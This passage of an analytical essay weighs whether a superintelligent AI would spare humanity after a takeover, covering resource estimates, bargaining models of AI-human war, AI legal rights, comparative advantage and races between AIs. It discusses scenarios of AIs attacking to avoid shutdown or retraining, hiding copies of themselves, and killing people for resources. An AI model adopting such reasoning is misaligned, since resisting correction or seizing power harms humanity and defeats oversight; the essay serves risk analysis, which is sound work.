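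Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes give similar figures. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would reduce the AIs' eventual resources by well under a billionth. Preserving the Earth as a living planet would take more resources than keeping people alive somewhere, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds that run on computers, might take a trillionth or less.

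These are guesses about an economy that nobody has seen, and the step from heat to months is the weakest part of them. But even if Greenblatt's estimate of a month is 60 times too low, the loss would still be under a billionth.

The AI would also have to make sure that the survivors didn't build a rival. Killing them may well be easier than monitoring them, as Soares believes, but the question here is how many more resources monitoring would take. Shulman replied that the AI could give every human several superintelligent guards, who could also work as support staff, using little energy compared with what human bodies use. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Both replies assume that the AI has already won. Before then, it would have few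 guards available and humanity would be a real threat to it.

### Bernard Arnault's 77 dollars

Some enthusiasts for faster AI development argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies by applying the Earth's share of sunlight to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire:

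$170 billion × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77.18

Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he would never notice the loss. Similarly, an AI with no interest in what lives on Earth would not leave a gap in its swarm just because the gap was small.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. The usual reason for hope is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that Sylvania's workers produce more than Freedonia could produce on Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived,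 but many were sent to glue factories because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

Commenters on the post objected that Arnault does give money away. One of them put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his wealth. Giving at random wouldn't help either, since he would run out of money before funding three billion causes at $77 each, and there are far more possible causes than that.

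Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault is a good answer to the argument from the size of the solar system, the only argument he set out to refute. It is a weaker guide to what an AI would do, because the Earth is hardly a random cause. As one commenter noted, Arnault has to refuse most requests because he couldn't afford to send everyone $77, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to save. Another commenter imagined a distant successor of today's models that regards humanity as one of its many predecessors, all with similar claims on it. An AI might see humanity that way, but most of those predecessors would be software, which takes few resources to keep.

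Christiano counters that people spend far more than a trillionth of what humanity produces, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, on not killing strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that an AI with even roughly as varied preferences would have to care remarkably little about people to refuse them a trillionth of its resources.

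### Small shares and large numbers

Fractions such as billionths and trillionths can obscure how much an AI would be giving up. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* estimates that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year, close to what Ord's rate implies. At that rate, an AI that delayed by a month would lose access to around 13 billion stars, more than one for every person alive.

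Whether this matters depends on how the AI values human lives. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but if each year of delay loses 160 billion stars, it would accept a delay of only about 26 minutes. An AI that adds up value in this way would wait a month only if it valued each person at more than a star.

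Christiano's argument works better for an AI that divides its resources among many aims, as a person might set aside a fixed share of their income for charity. To such an AI, a trillionth of its resources is a tiny share, however large the total. The argument also works for an AI that gains less from each extra star the more it has. People are mostly like this, and Christiano's examples are all about people. An AI whose main goal grows in proportion to its resources is less likely to see sparing humanity as a small sacrifice, even if it does care about each of us.

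### Would an AI care at all?

If an AI would give up this little by sparing humanity, much depends on whether it would care about people even slightly. Christiano and Soares argued about this at length in 2023.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we can observe, and Christiano points out that they care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. He thinks humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to it. Training might produce something similar in AIs for several reasons. Their preferences will probably be a messy mix of many parts, and the more parts there are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of the total is concern for humans. Acting on so small a concern would take almost no resources, so there is little pressure on training to remove it. AIs also learn by imitating people, who are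 often kind, and developers reward them for appearing kind. Christiano could imagine the chance that an AI cares about us at all being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

He takes seriously the objection that evolution shaped human instincts while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. He accepts that an AI's kindness would eventually disappear if its training included enough cases in which kindness was a real handicap.

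Soares thinks giving an AI a slight but lasting concern for people would be almost as hard as giving it the full set of human values, because there are a great many ways to care about "what people want" and only a few are good for us. For example, an AI could grant every wish, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Similarly, an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and those preferences don't determine the answer.

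Soares also doubts that people are kind in the sense Christiano means. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would be more likely to teach them friendship than to give them what they wanted. An AI that cared about humanity in the same way might replace us with the altered version described earlier, which Soares calls a facsimile. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't count the facsimile as our survival.

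Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. People who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it usually try something else. They only need to notice that the creatures would rather not die, which doesn't take a complete theory of what the creatures would want on reflection. A commenter on Soares's post suggested an even less demanding motive, a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. An AI with that motive would avoid intruding on existing people but have no wish to create new ones. Facsimiles of people would not satisfy the motive, because making them means replacing the people who exist.

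Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, doubts that such motives would last. He expects an AI that thought hard enough about "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to find the ideas confused and drop them, much as modern people no longer organise their lives around spirits thought to make plants grow. Christiano replied that this is a prediction about human beings, who have the same ideas, and that he doesn't expect people to lose 99 percent of their kindness by thinking about it.

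Christiano makes the stronger case on whether an AI would care at all. Humans are the only example we have, and they support his view. Soares gives no strong reason to think that human kindness was a fluke. But we can learn little from the human example about Soares's other worry, because no human has ever had the power to replace a species with a version they preferred. We don't know how much of our respect for other creatures would remain if we had that power. During the exchange, Soares shifted slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them.

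### When slight concern is not enough

An AI that cares slightly about real people could still let them die if it were impatient. If it valued everything one percent less for each year it had to wait, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.08 percent. That is more than 50 million times the loss in galaxies, and a concern worth a millionth of its resources would be far too little to make it wait. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow conquest and more reason to accept a deal now. Competition could have a similar effect, since an AI racing others might lose much of its share by waiting.

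The AI might also never get around to sparing humanity. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are almost always bad at pursuing very minor aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their other activities, because organising the work takes more effort than the aim is worth to them. Most people would pay a cent to save a rare beetle, but few have ever done so. He thinks that AIs running a vast industrial expansion may be better at this, and that an AI that knew it cared about people would probably act on it. This seems right for an AI that can assign a copy of itself to the job using almost no resources.

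The cost of keeping humans alive could also rise. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI that would pay one dollar to keep you alive. That is enough while air, water and warmth are free. Once machines are taking the Earth apart, you need a sealed habitat with its own oxygen and food, which costs more than a dollar.

Even an AI willing to keep humans alive may have no interest in saving the planet. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very slight concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them alive in a shelter. Such a shelter would need relatively little power. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives. Growing food indoors would take many times more power, but the total would still be a small fraction of that sunlight.

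Keeping people as uploads would take even fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, the data for everyone now alive would fit in about 130 grams. Christiano grants that an AI that gave humans only a trillionth of its concern might keep them in some such form, but he doesn't think they would have to die at all if it gave them a billionth. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over. By his standard, an AI that uploaded everyone and ran the copies in comfort could still have killed most people.

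## When an AI and humanity would fight instead of making a deal

The estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity mostly assume that it has already won. Before then, people could still shut down power stations and bomb data centres, and an AI that tried to kill them might fail. Both sides could therefore gain from an agreement in which the AI left people a share of the world's resources and people let it pursue its goals with the rest.

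States are often in a similar position, yet they sometimes go to war. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account of why in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and damaging fight, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this bargaining model to AI and argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially serious between AIs and people.

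### The range of possible deals

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. The AI would win a war with a probability of 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The AI can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, and humanity can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. These add up to only 80, because the war destroys the other 20. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is therefore at least as good for both sides as fighting. Even an AI that doesn't care about people would rather have 70 for certain than a war worth 60.

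Goldstein sets up the costs slightly differently. War destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes what is left. If the AI wins with probability *p*, it can expect a share of *p*(1 − *d*), and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). When *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, the possible deals give the AI between 56% and 76% of the resources.

In either version, the loser gets none of the resources, but the model does not specify whether the loser dies. An AI victory is a takeover. It leads to human extinction only if the AI kills everyone while winning or has no reason to spare the survivors afterwards.

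### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose that the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, while people put it at 0.5. The AI expects 80 from a war and people expect 40, so no division of 100 can give both sides what they expect from fighting. With these costs, no deal is possible if each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does and their estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart. Pessimism on both sides doesn't prevent a deal. If the AI put its chance of winning at 0.5 and people put the AI's chance at 0.9, the AI would settle for 40 and people would settle for nothing.

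Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. AIs and people have never fought a war, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, with weapons that have no track record. AIs also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and people have little insight into how AIs make decisions.

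All this creates uncertainty, but Goldstein acknowledges that two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He expects disagreement partly because AIs and people may analyse evidence in very different ways, and partly because people may still think of AIs as docile tools long after they have stopped being docile. Each side also has a reason to bluff. An AI that knew it was strong might have trouble proving it, because if it revealed a hidden copy of itself or a flaw in a military network, people would delete the copy or fix the flaw. This seems to be the most serious difficulty, since better forecasting by the AI would not solve it. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and more research on how AIs work internally, which would at least help people check an AI's claims.

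Disagreement makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When the AI is getting stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose everyone knows that the AI would have a 70% chance of winning a war today and a 95% chance in a few years. By then it could expect 85 from a war, so people could expect at most 15 from a deal. They can expect 20 by fighting now, so they have reason to attack.

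Yet both sides would prefer a permanent split of 75 for the AI and 25 for humanity to a war today. The AI could promise to keep to that split, but people can foresee that it would gain by breaking its promise once it was stronger, so they can't trust it. This is called a commitment problem. Powell (2006) puts commitment problems at the centre of the explanation of war because they can lead to fighting even when neither side lacks information. With the costs of war used here, people have reason to attack whenever they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise by more than 20 points.

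That calculation leaves out the years in between. If the AI grew stronger slowly, it could compensate people by letting them have more of the resources in the meantime. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational parties may be able to avoid fighting by bargaining as power gradually shifts. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to cause them because some abilities appear abruptly as developers train larger models and because AIs may speed up the development of better AIs. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to prevent such a shift.

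Some of the deals an AI and humanity would most want to make would shift the balance of power between them. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. An off switch is also hard to divide. The two sides could toss a coin for it, but the loser would have a strong incentive to ignore the result. Powell argues more generally that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Goldstein's main remedy is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

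An AI can follow the same reasoning as people. If it expects them to attack before it grows stronger, it has reason to attack first. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig warns that an AI and humanity could each be vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. He concludes that attempts to control an AI might cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Bostrom mentioned in 2012 that an AI might see people as a threat, so Totschnig overstates his case when he says that earlier writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, neglected this possibility. But he is right to stress that people's precautions could make them threatening to an AI.

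Goldstein's version of the model supports Totschnig up to a point. An AI that expects people to shut it down gets nothing from peace, whereas the expected value of fighting, *p*(1 − *d*), is greater than zero however small *p* is. Such an AI would have reason to fight even with a 1 percent chance of winning. But effective controls would also keep that chance low, so an AI under tight control may be more likely to rebel than one left alone, but it is much less likely to succeed. Totschnig's argument therefore seems a better reason to offer AIs an alternative to shutdown than to give up on controlling them. Researchers have begun to test how present models behave when they face replacement.

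### Keeping a war limited

The last of Goldstein's three main causes concerns how destructive a war would become. He supposes that each side can fight a limited war or a total one. If both fight a limited war, each gets 0.4 of the resources, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching the other, and on these figures restraint is the better choice only if you think the other side is more likely than not to show it too.

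Human enemies often manage this without an explicit agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are conspicuous places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples include a coastline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points usually work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, an army that spares the enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its cities in return.

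Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in exchange for AIs sparing theirs. Biological weapons could kill people without harming AIs, and people might be unable to destroy the AIs' computers without bombing the cities that house them. A war over resources could then have no limit on killing and end in human extinction. But an AI may have a reason for restraint even if people can't offer the same in return, for example if it needs them to run its power stations and so can't risk releasing a plague.

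Goldstein suggests creating focal points, for example by giving AIs a physical territory such as Antarctica. Another option is to publish "price lists" for acts of war, as the physicist Leo Szilard proposed. In a war with AIs, such a list might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. These measures could limit a war, but a secure territory would also make the AIs stronger, which could make war more likely.

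### What happens as the gap widens

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, because much weaker AIs would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The most that people can get from a deal is what they could expect to win by fighting, without deducting their own losses, plus the losses the AI would avoid by not fighting. Both amounts shrink as the AI grows stronger.

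| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that humanity could get, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Even the last row might be enough to keep everyone alive. If the 100 stands for everything the AI could eventually control, keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of it. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a war would therefore do better to spare people than to fight them, if sparing them removed that risk.

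But people can't easily stop being a danger to the AI and stay safe themselves. The AI is at risk as long as they keep their weapons and their ability to build a rival AI. If they give these up, they can no longer punish it for breaking its word, and an indifferent AI would then kill them for any gain at all. An AI that cared slightly about people might keep its promise, but only because it cared.

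The bargaining model is therefore not very reassuring about a superintelligence. While the two sides are roughly equal in strength, each has reason to fear the other, but each can also inflict losses on the other in a fight. Once the AI is far stronger, people's survival again depends on whether *w*, the AI's concern for them, is greater than *g*, its gain from killing them. A deal made earlier would help only if people could still enforce it at that point.

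### Would legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights. Goldstein's co-author, Peter Salib, is a law professor at the University of Houston. They too are mainly concerned with AIs of moderate power, and they begin with this game, in which the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

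| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" means trying to disempower or destroy the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

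Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes both sides towards fighting. Companies own the AIs they build, and if an AI shares 40 percent of a company's goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company gets the benefit, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects the company to shut it down.

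People could instead give AIs a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this raises the payoff of an AI that obeys while people exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers humanity's from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone for 3,000. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the scheme fails, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI prefer obeying to war, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Because the right only transfers value from people to AIs, the AIs also have reason to expect people to take it back.

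Trade creates value for both sides. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because there might be no court left after a breach, but courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 of them, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. The game becomes:

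| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

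Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust the two sides need. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, it is the better choice as long as the other side is at least 17 percent likely to trade. If it is worth 6,000, the other side must be at least 50 percent likely to trade, and if it is worth only 5,001, each side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that people intend to cooperate.

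The model also overstates the case for trade because it leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each bargain is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is always better.

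Another assumption is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks. An AI that could keep its earnings might make 1,667 bargains, attack, and finish with 10,001. It would have no reason to attack while it expected future trade to be worth more than the attack, but it would have a reason once it expected trade to end.

Trade can also shift the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely, yet the computing time in their example could help an AI do both. They answer that an AI able to defeat humanity still has no reason to do so if trade is worth more to it than victory. Their proposal seems worth considering for a period when AIs are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need people. The length of that period depends on how long people have something an AI would rather trade for than take by force.

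### What comparative advantage guarantees

The hope that trade would remain worthwhile even if AIs were better than us at everything rests on comparative advantage. The hours in Yudkowsky's example of Freedonia and Sylvania show where the gains come from:

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
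| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. Freedonia therefore makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs.

The theorem guarantees that if two parties give up different amounts of one good to make another, they can trade at some rate that makes both better off than leaving each other alone would. It doesn't compare trading with taking what the other party has. Suppose the scarce resource is machine time, which either country could use. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but seizing Sylvania's machines would give it 50 more hours, enough to make almost twice as many hotdogs and buns as it originally wanted.

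*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more extreme example. You need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you swap a video for two of its hamburgers, you save 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you spent on one. Taking those 10,000 joules would gain it a thousand times as much as the trade. If a failed attempt would lose it only the trade, it should try to take the energy whenever its chance of success is better than one in a thousand.

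This also suggests a reason not to rely too heavily on evidence from human trade. According to the post, one nation is rarely better than another at everything, and much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would struggle to replace. An AI that could build better workers would not have that problem.

Salib and Goldstein accept that comparative advantage can fail, and argue that whether it does depends on what the AI is short of. People need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But people don't need computer chips, so an AI short of chips might pay them to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable, such as finding prime numbers. It could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, which it could spare more easily.

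The argument from comparative advantage is good while chips are scarce and people already know how to do the work. It is less convincing over the long run, because an AI can make more chips and build machines to look after them. Both take energy, materials and land, which people also need. An AI short of chips would then also have a reason to take those resources, and comparative advantage would protect people only while replacing them took more resources than keeping them.

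## How competition between AIs could kill people none of them wants to harm

A single dominant AI would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by sparing people, so even a very slight concern for them could save them. An AI with a rival may lose far more by sparing them. If people could still build the rival, the AI has a reason to stop them, perhaps by killing them. If the rival already exists, people may die because either AI would risk losing to the other if it slowed down to protect them.

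### People as the makers of a rival

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to make sure they never built a second superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* likewise argues that an AI that could easily get rid of all its rivals for good would probably do so.

Even an AI with a long lead has a good reason to prevent people from launching a rival. Suppose that an AI's industry doubles every month and that people launch an equally capable second AI a year after the first. The second AI would always be 12 doublings behind. If neither attacked the other, the second would end up with about one part in 4,100 of all resources, which is over 200,000 times the billionth of resources that sparing people might take.

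But it could do that without killing anyone by giving people the superintelligent guards Shulman proposed. He added that the guards would just be more copies of the secure AIs and robots already running everything else. Like Shulman, Christiano thinks this would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources.

Which side is right depends on how powerful the AI is. An AI that runs on a few thousand rented servers and has no robots can't guard eight billion people. It would struggle to kill them too, and it would still need them to keep the electricity on. Soares's argument is strongest for an AI that has just become able to do without people but can't yet watch them all. If it could release an engineered virus, that might be the quickest way to stop anyone from training a rival. Christiano accepts this for weaker AIs. He thinks they might carry out threats to make people back down, or find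 that killing people is the only reliable way to stop them from being a danger.

Once the AI has a large robot industry, Shulman and Christiano have the better argument. It could reach that point quickly. An AI with one guard robot for every thousand people would have one for each person after ten doublings, which would take ten months at the rate above. In the meantime, it could destroy the chip factories and data centres that people would need to build a rival. That might kill a great many people, but it wouldn't require killing everyone.

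In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody takes the argument much further and concludes that an AI built to destroy its rivals would have to exterminate humanity, because people could always make more rivals. The writer also argues that destroying an AI takes much less effort than killing people all over the planet. If so, an AI might do better to deal with new rivals as they appear.

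MIRI argues that even an AI too powerful for people to threaten would probably wipe them out, because its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. An AI that cared slightly about people could avoid this by building more slowly or elsewhere, but a rival AI could make either option much harder.

### A race between two AIs

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between AIs, in which growing a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share. He considers this more likely than the case Soares wrote about, in which an indifferent AI kills people for resources.

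Christiano gave no figures for this, but a simple example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose two equal AIs, A and B, each double their industry every 30 days. A loses three days because it takes the trouble to keep its factories from making the Earth uninhabitable. After that, both grow at the same rate as before, so A stays three days behind. Its share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2^(delay / doubling time)) = 1 / (1 + 2^(3/30)) ≈ 48.3%

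A has lost 1.7 percent of everything by waiting three days. A single dominant AI that waited as long would lose only about 1.5 trillionths, the share that the expansion of the universe would put out of reach. Having a rival makes the loss from the same delay more than ten billion times as large.

The loss is larger when growth is faster. The table gives A's final share after various delays.

| Doubling time | 1 day's delay | 3 days' delay | 30 days' delay |
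|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 49.95% | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 49.4% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| A week | 47.5% | 42.6% | 4.9% |

The share A would lose by keeping the Earth livable depends on how many doublings it misses. If it missed one, its share would fall from a half to a third, whether a doubling took a year or an afternoon. With explosive growth, sparing people would delay an AI by only hours or days. That is reassuring if a single AI dominates, but not if AIs are racing, because even a delay that short could mean missing a doubling.

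Now suppose both AIs care slightly about people, and either one alone could make the Earth uninhabitable by refusing to wait three days. The numbers are percentages of everything the two AIs will eventually control.

| | B races | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 50 each; people die | A gets 51.7, B gets 48.3; people die |
| **A waits** | A gets 48.3, B gets 51.7; people die | 50 each; people live |

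Suppose each AI would give up at most a millionth of everything, or 0.0001 percent, to keep people alive. If B races, A loses 1.7 percent by waiting and saves nobody. If B waits, A gains 1.7 percent by racing, which is 17,000 times what human survival is worth to it. So A races whatever B does, and B races for the same reason. Each ends up with 50 percent, the same as if both had waited, but everyone is dead, which both AIs consider a worse outcome.

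An AI that cared much more would still need some trust in the other. Waiting is the better choice only if the value it puts on human survival, multiplied by the probability it gives to the other AI waiting, is greater than 1.7 percent. An AI that valued human survival at 5 percent of everything would wait if it thought its rival was at least 35 percent likely to wait too. An AI that valued it at 1 percent would race even if it was sure the other would wait.

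In a war, A could have even more to lose. If the AI with more industry could defeat the other outright, A might lose everything because of a three-day delay. The AIs would also have reasons to attack people directly. If one AI still relied on human engineers to run its power stations, its enemy would have a reason to kill those engineers, much as armies have bombed munitions workers.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would make any fight over resources short.

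Fast growth makes a close race between AIs more dangerous but also less likely. With weekly doubling, an AI that started a month before its rival would be about 20 times as large, and might win before the rival could seriously compete. One commenter on Soares's post expected AIs to take about three years to go from doing a fifth of AI research to doing all of it, and perhaps another six months to approach the limits of intelligence. On that timetable, a project a few months behind could still be a serious competitor. The commenter thought it plausible that several groups would compete, but no more than 80 percent likely.

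### How selection could remove slight concern

The two AIs in the example decide to race because they understand their position. Competition could have a similar result even if no AI made that decision. Suppose some AIs hold back for people's sake and so grow more slowly than the many others. Even if none of them ever changes its mind, the AIs that don't hold back come to own most of the resources and build most of the next generation of AIs. Slight concern for people then becomes rare because the AIs that act on it fall behind.

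In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the general mechanism for civilisations spreading through space. He describes colonists who settle at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and then launch seeds towards other oases. Most seeds are lost on the way, and the first to reach an unclaimed oasis keeps it.

A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but they leave later. Suppose a colony could wait 100 years and launch enough seeds for two to survive, or wait 60 years and launch enough for one. The colony that waits longer has more descendants at first. But the other colony's descendants gain 40 years at every stop, so after enough stops they are the only ones at the front. Hanson shows that the front reaches a steady state only when each colony there leaves an average of one surviving successor. If colonies at the front could leave more,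 some could give up the extra successors for speed and pull ahead. Whatever the first colonists cared about, those at the front eventually care mainly about "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

The process is wasteful, but it doesn't use up everything. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, because colonists in a hurry skip any resource that takes too long to exploit. His model allows for a single untouched solar system in a region the wave has already crossed. This offers people little protection if the race starts on Earth, where their power stations, mines and farmland would be among the quickest resources to reach.

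Hanson's result assumes that colonists have varied goals and act independently, that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work. He doesn't treat it as a firm forecast. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he gives a similar set of assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

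Selection would have much less time to work before people's fate was settled. Humanity's present energy use would have to double only about 44 times to equal the sun's output. Suppose A and B start equal, but A's concern for people makes it grow 10 percent more slowly. By the time B has doubled 44 times, A has less than 5 percent of the total. If A grows 1 percent more slowly, it still has 42 percent. If it grows a millionth more slowly, its share falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Selection over this period would remove concern that slowed an AI down a lot, but would hardly affect concern that barely slowed it.

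Selection might also be weak later. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances, whereas settlement over very long distances involves few generations. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would fly directly from the sun to other galaxies, without generations of colonies in between.

A patient AI can also protect many of its goals from selection by putting them off. If it wants to fill the galaxies with art, it can race as hard as its rivals for a billion years and make the art afterwards. But it can't put off sparing people who would die in the race, unless reviving them later as uploads counts as sparing them.

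### When the race would be deadly

Competition between AIs is dangerous to people if sparing them slows an AI down, if an early lead turns into a lasting share, and if the AIs can't enforce an agreement.

Sparing people would put an AI at the greatest disadvantage early in the competition. Suppose people still use half of the world's energy, and A and B use a quarter each. If A seizes the people's half, it has three times as much as B and, if both then grow at the same rate, ends up with 75 percent of the total. But if both AIs have already doubled their energy use ten times, mostly in space, taking the people's energy raises A's share from 50 to only 50.05 percent. By then, a much weaker concern for people would be enough for A to spare them. Keeping the Earth cool would also delay an AI less, since one that already had its main factories on Mercury would have little reason to build more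 on Earth.

The example probably exaggerates how long a small lead would last. At 80 percent of the speed of light, a probe would take about three million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Three days is less than three billionths of that, so B could lose the race if its probe was very slightly slower or hit more dust. Even on a trip to the nearest star, three days is only about 0.15 percent of the journey. The lead would matter much more if B could use it to destroy A or shut it out of space while both were still in the solar system.

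Whether it could do that depends on how easily A could defend itself. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself using far fewer resources than invaders would need to take it. If the same were true inside the solar system, an AI that fell slightly behind would still be fairly safe. It could spare people without risking everything, though it might miss out on some unclaimed resources.

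An agreement would do the most to remove the danger. If A and B both wait three days, each still gets half, and together they lose only 1.5 trillionths of what they could have gained. So two AIs that cared about people at all would have a strong reason to agree to leave the Earth alone, if each could hold the other to the agreement.

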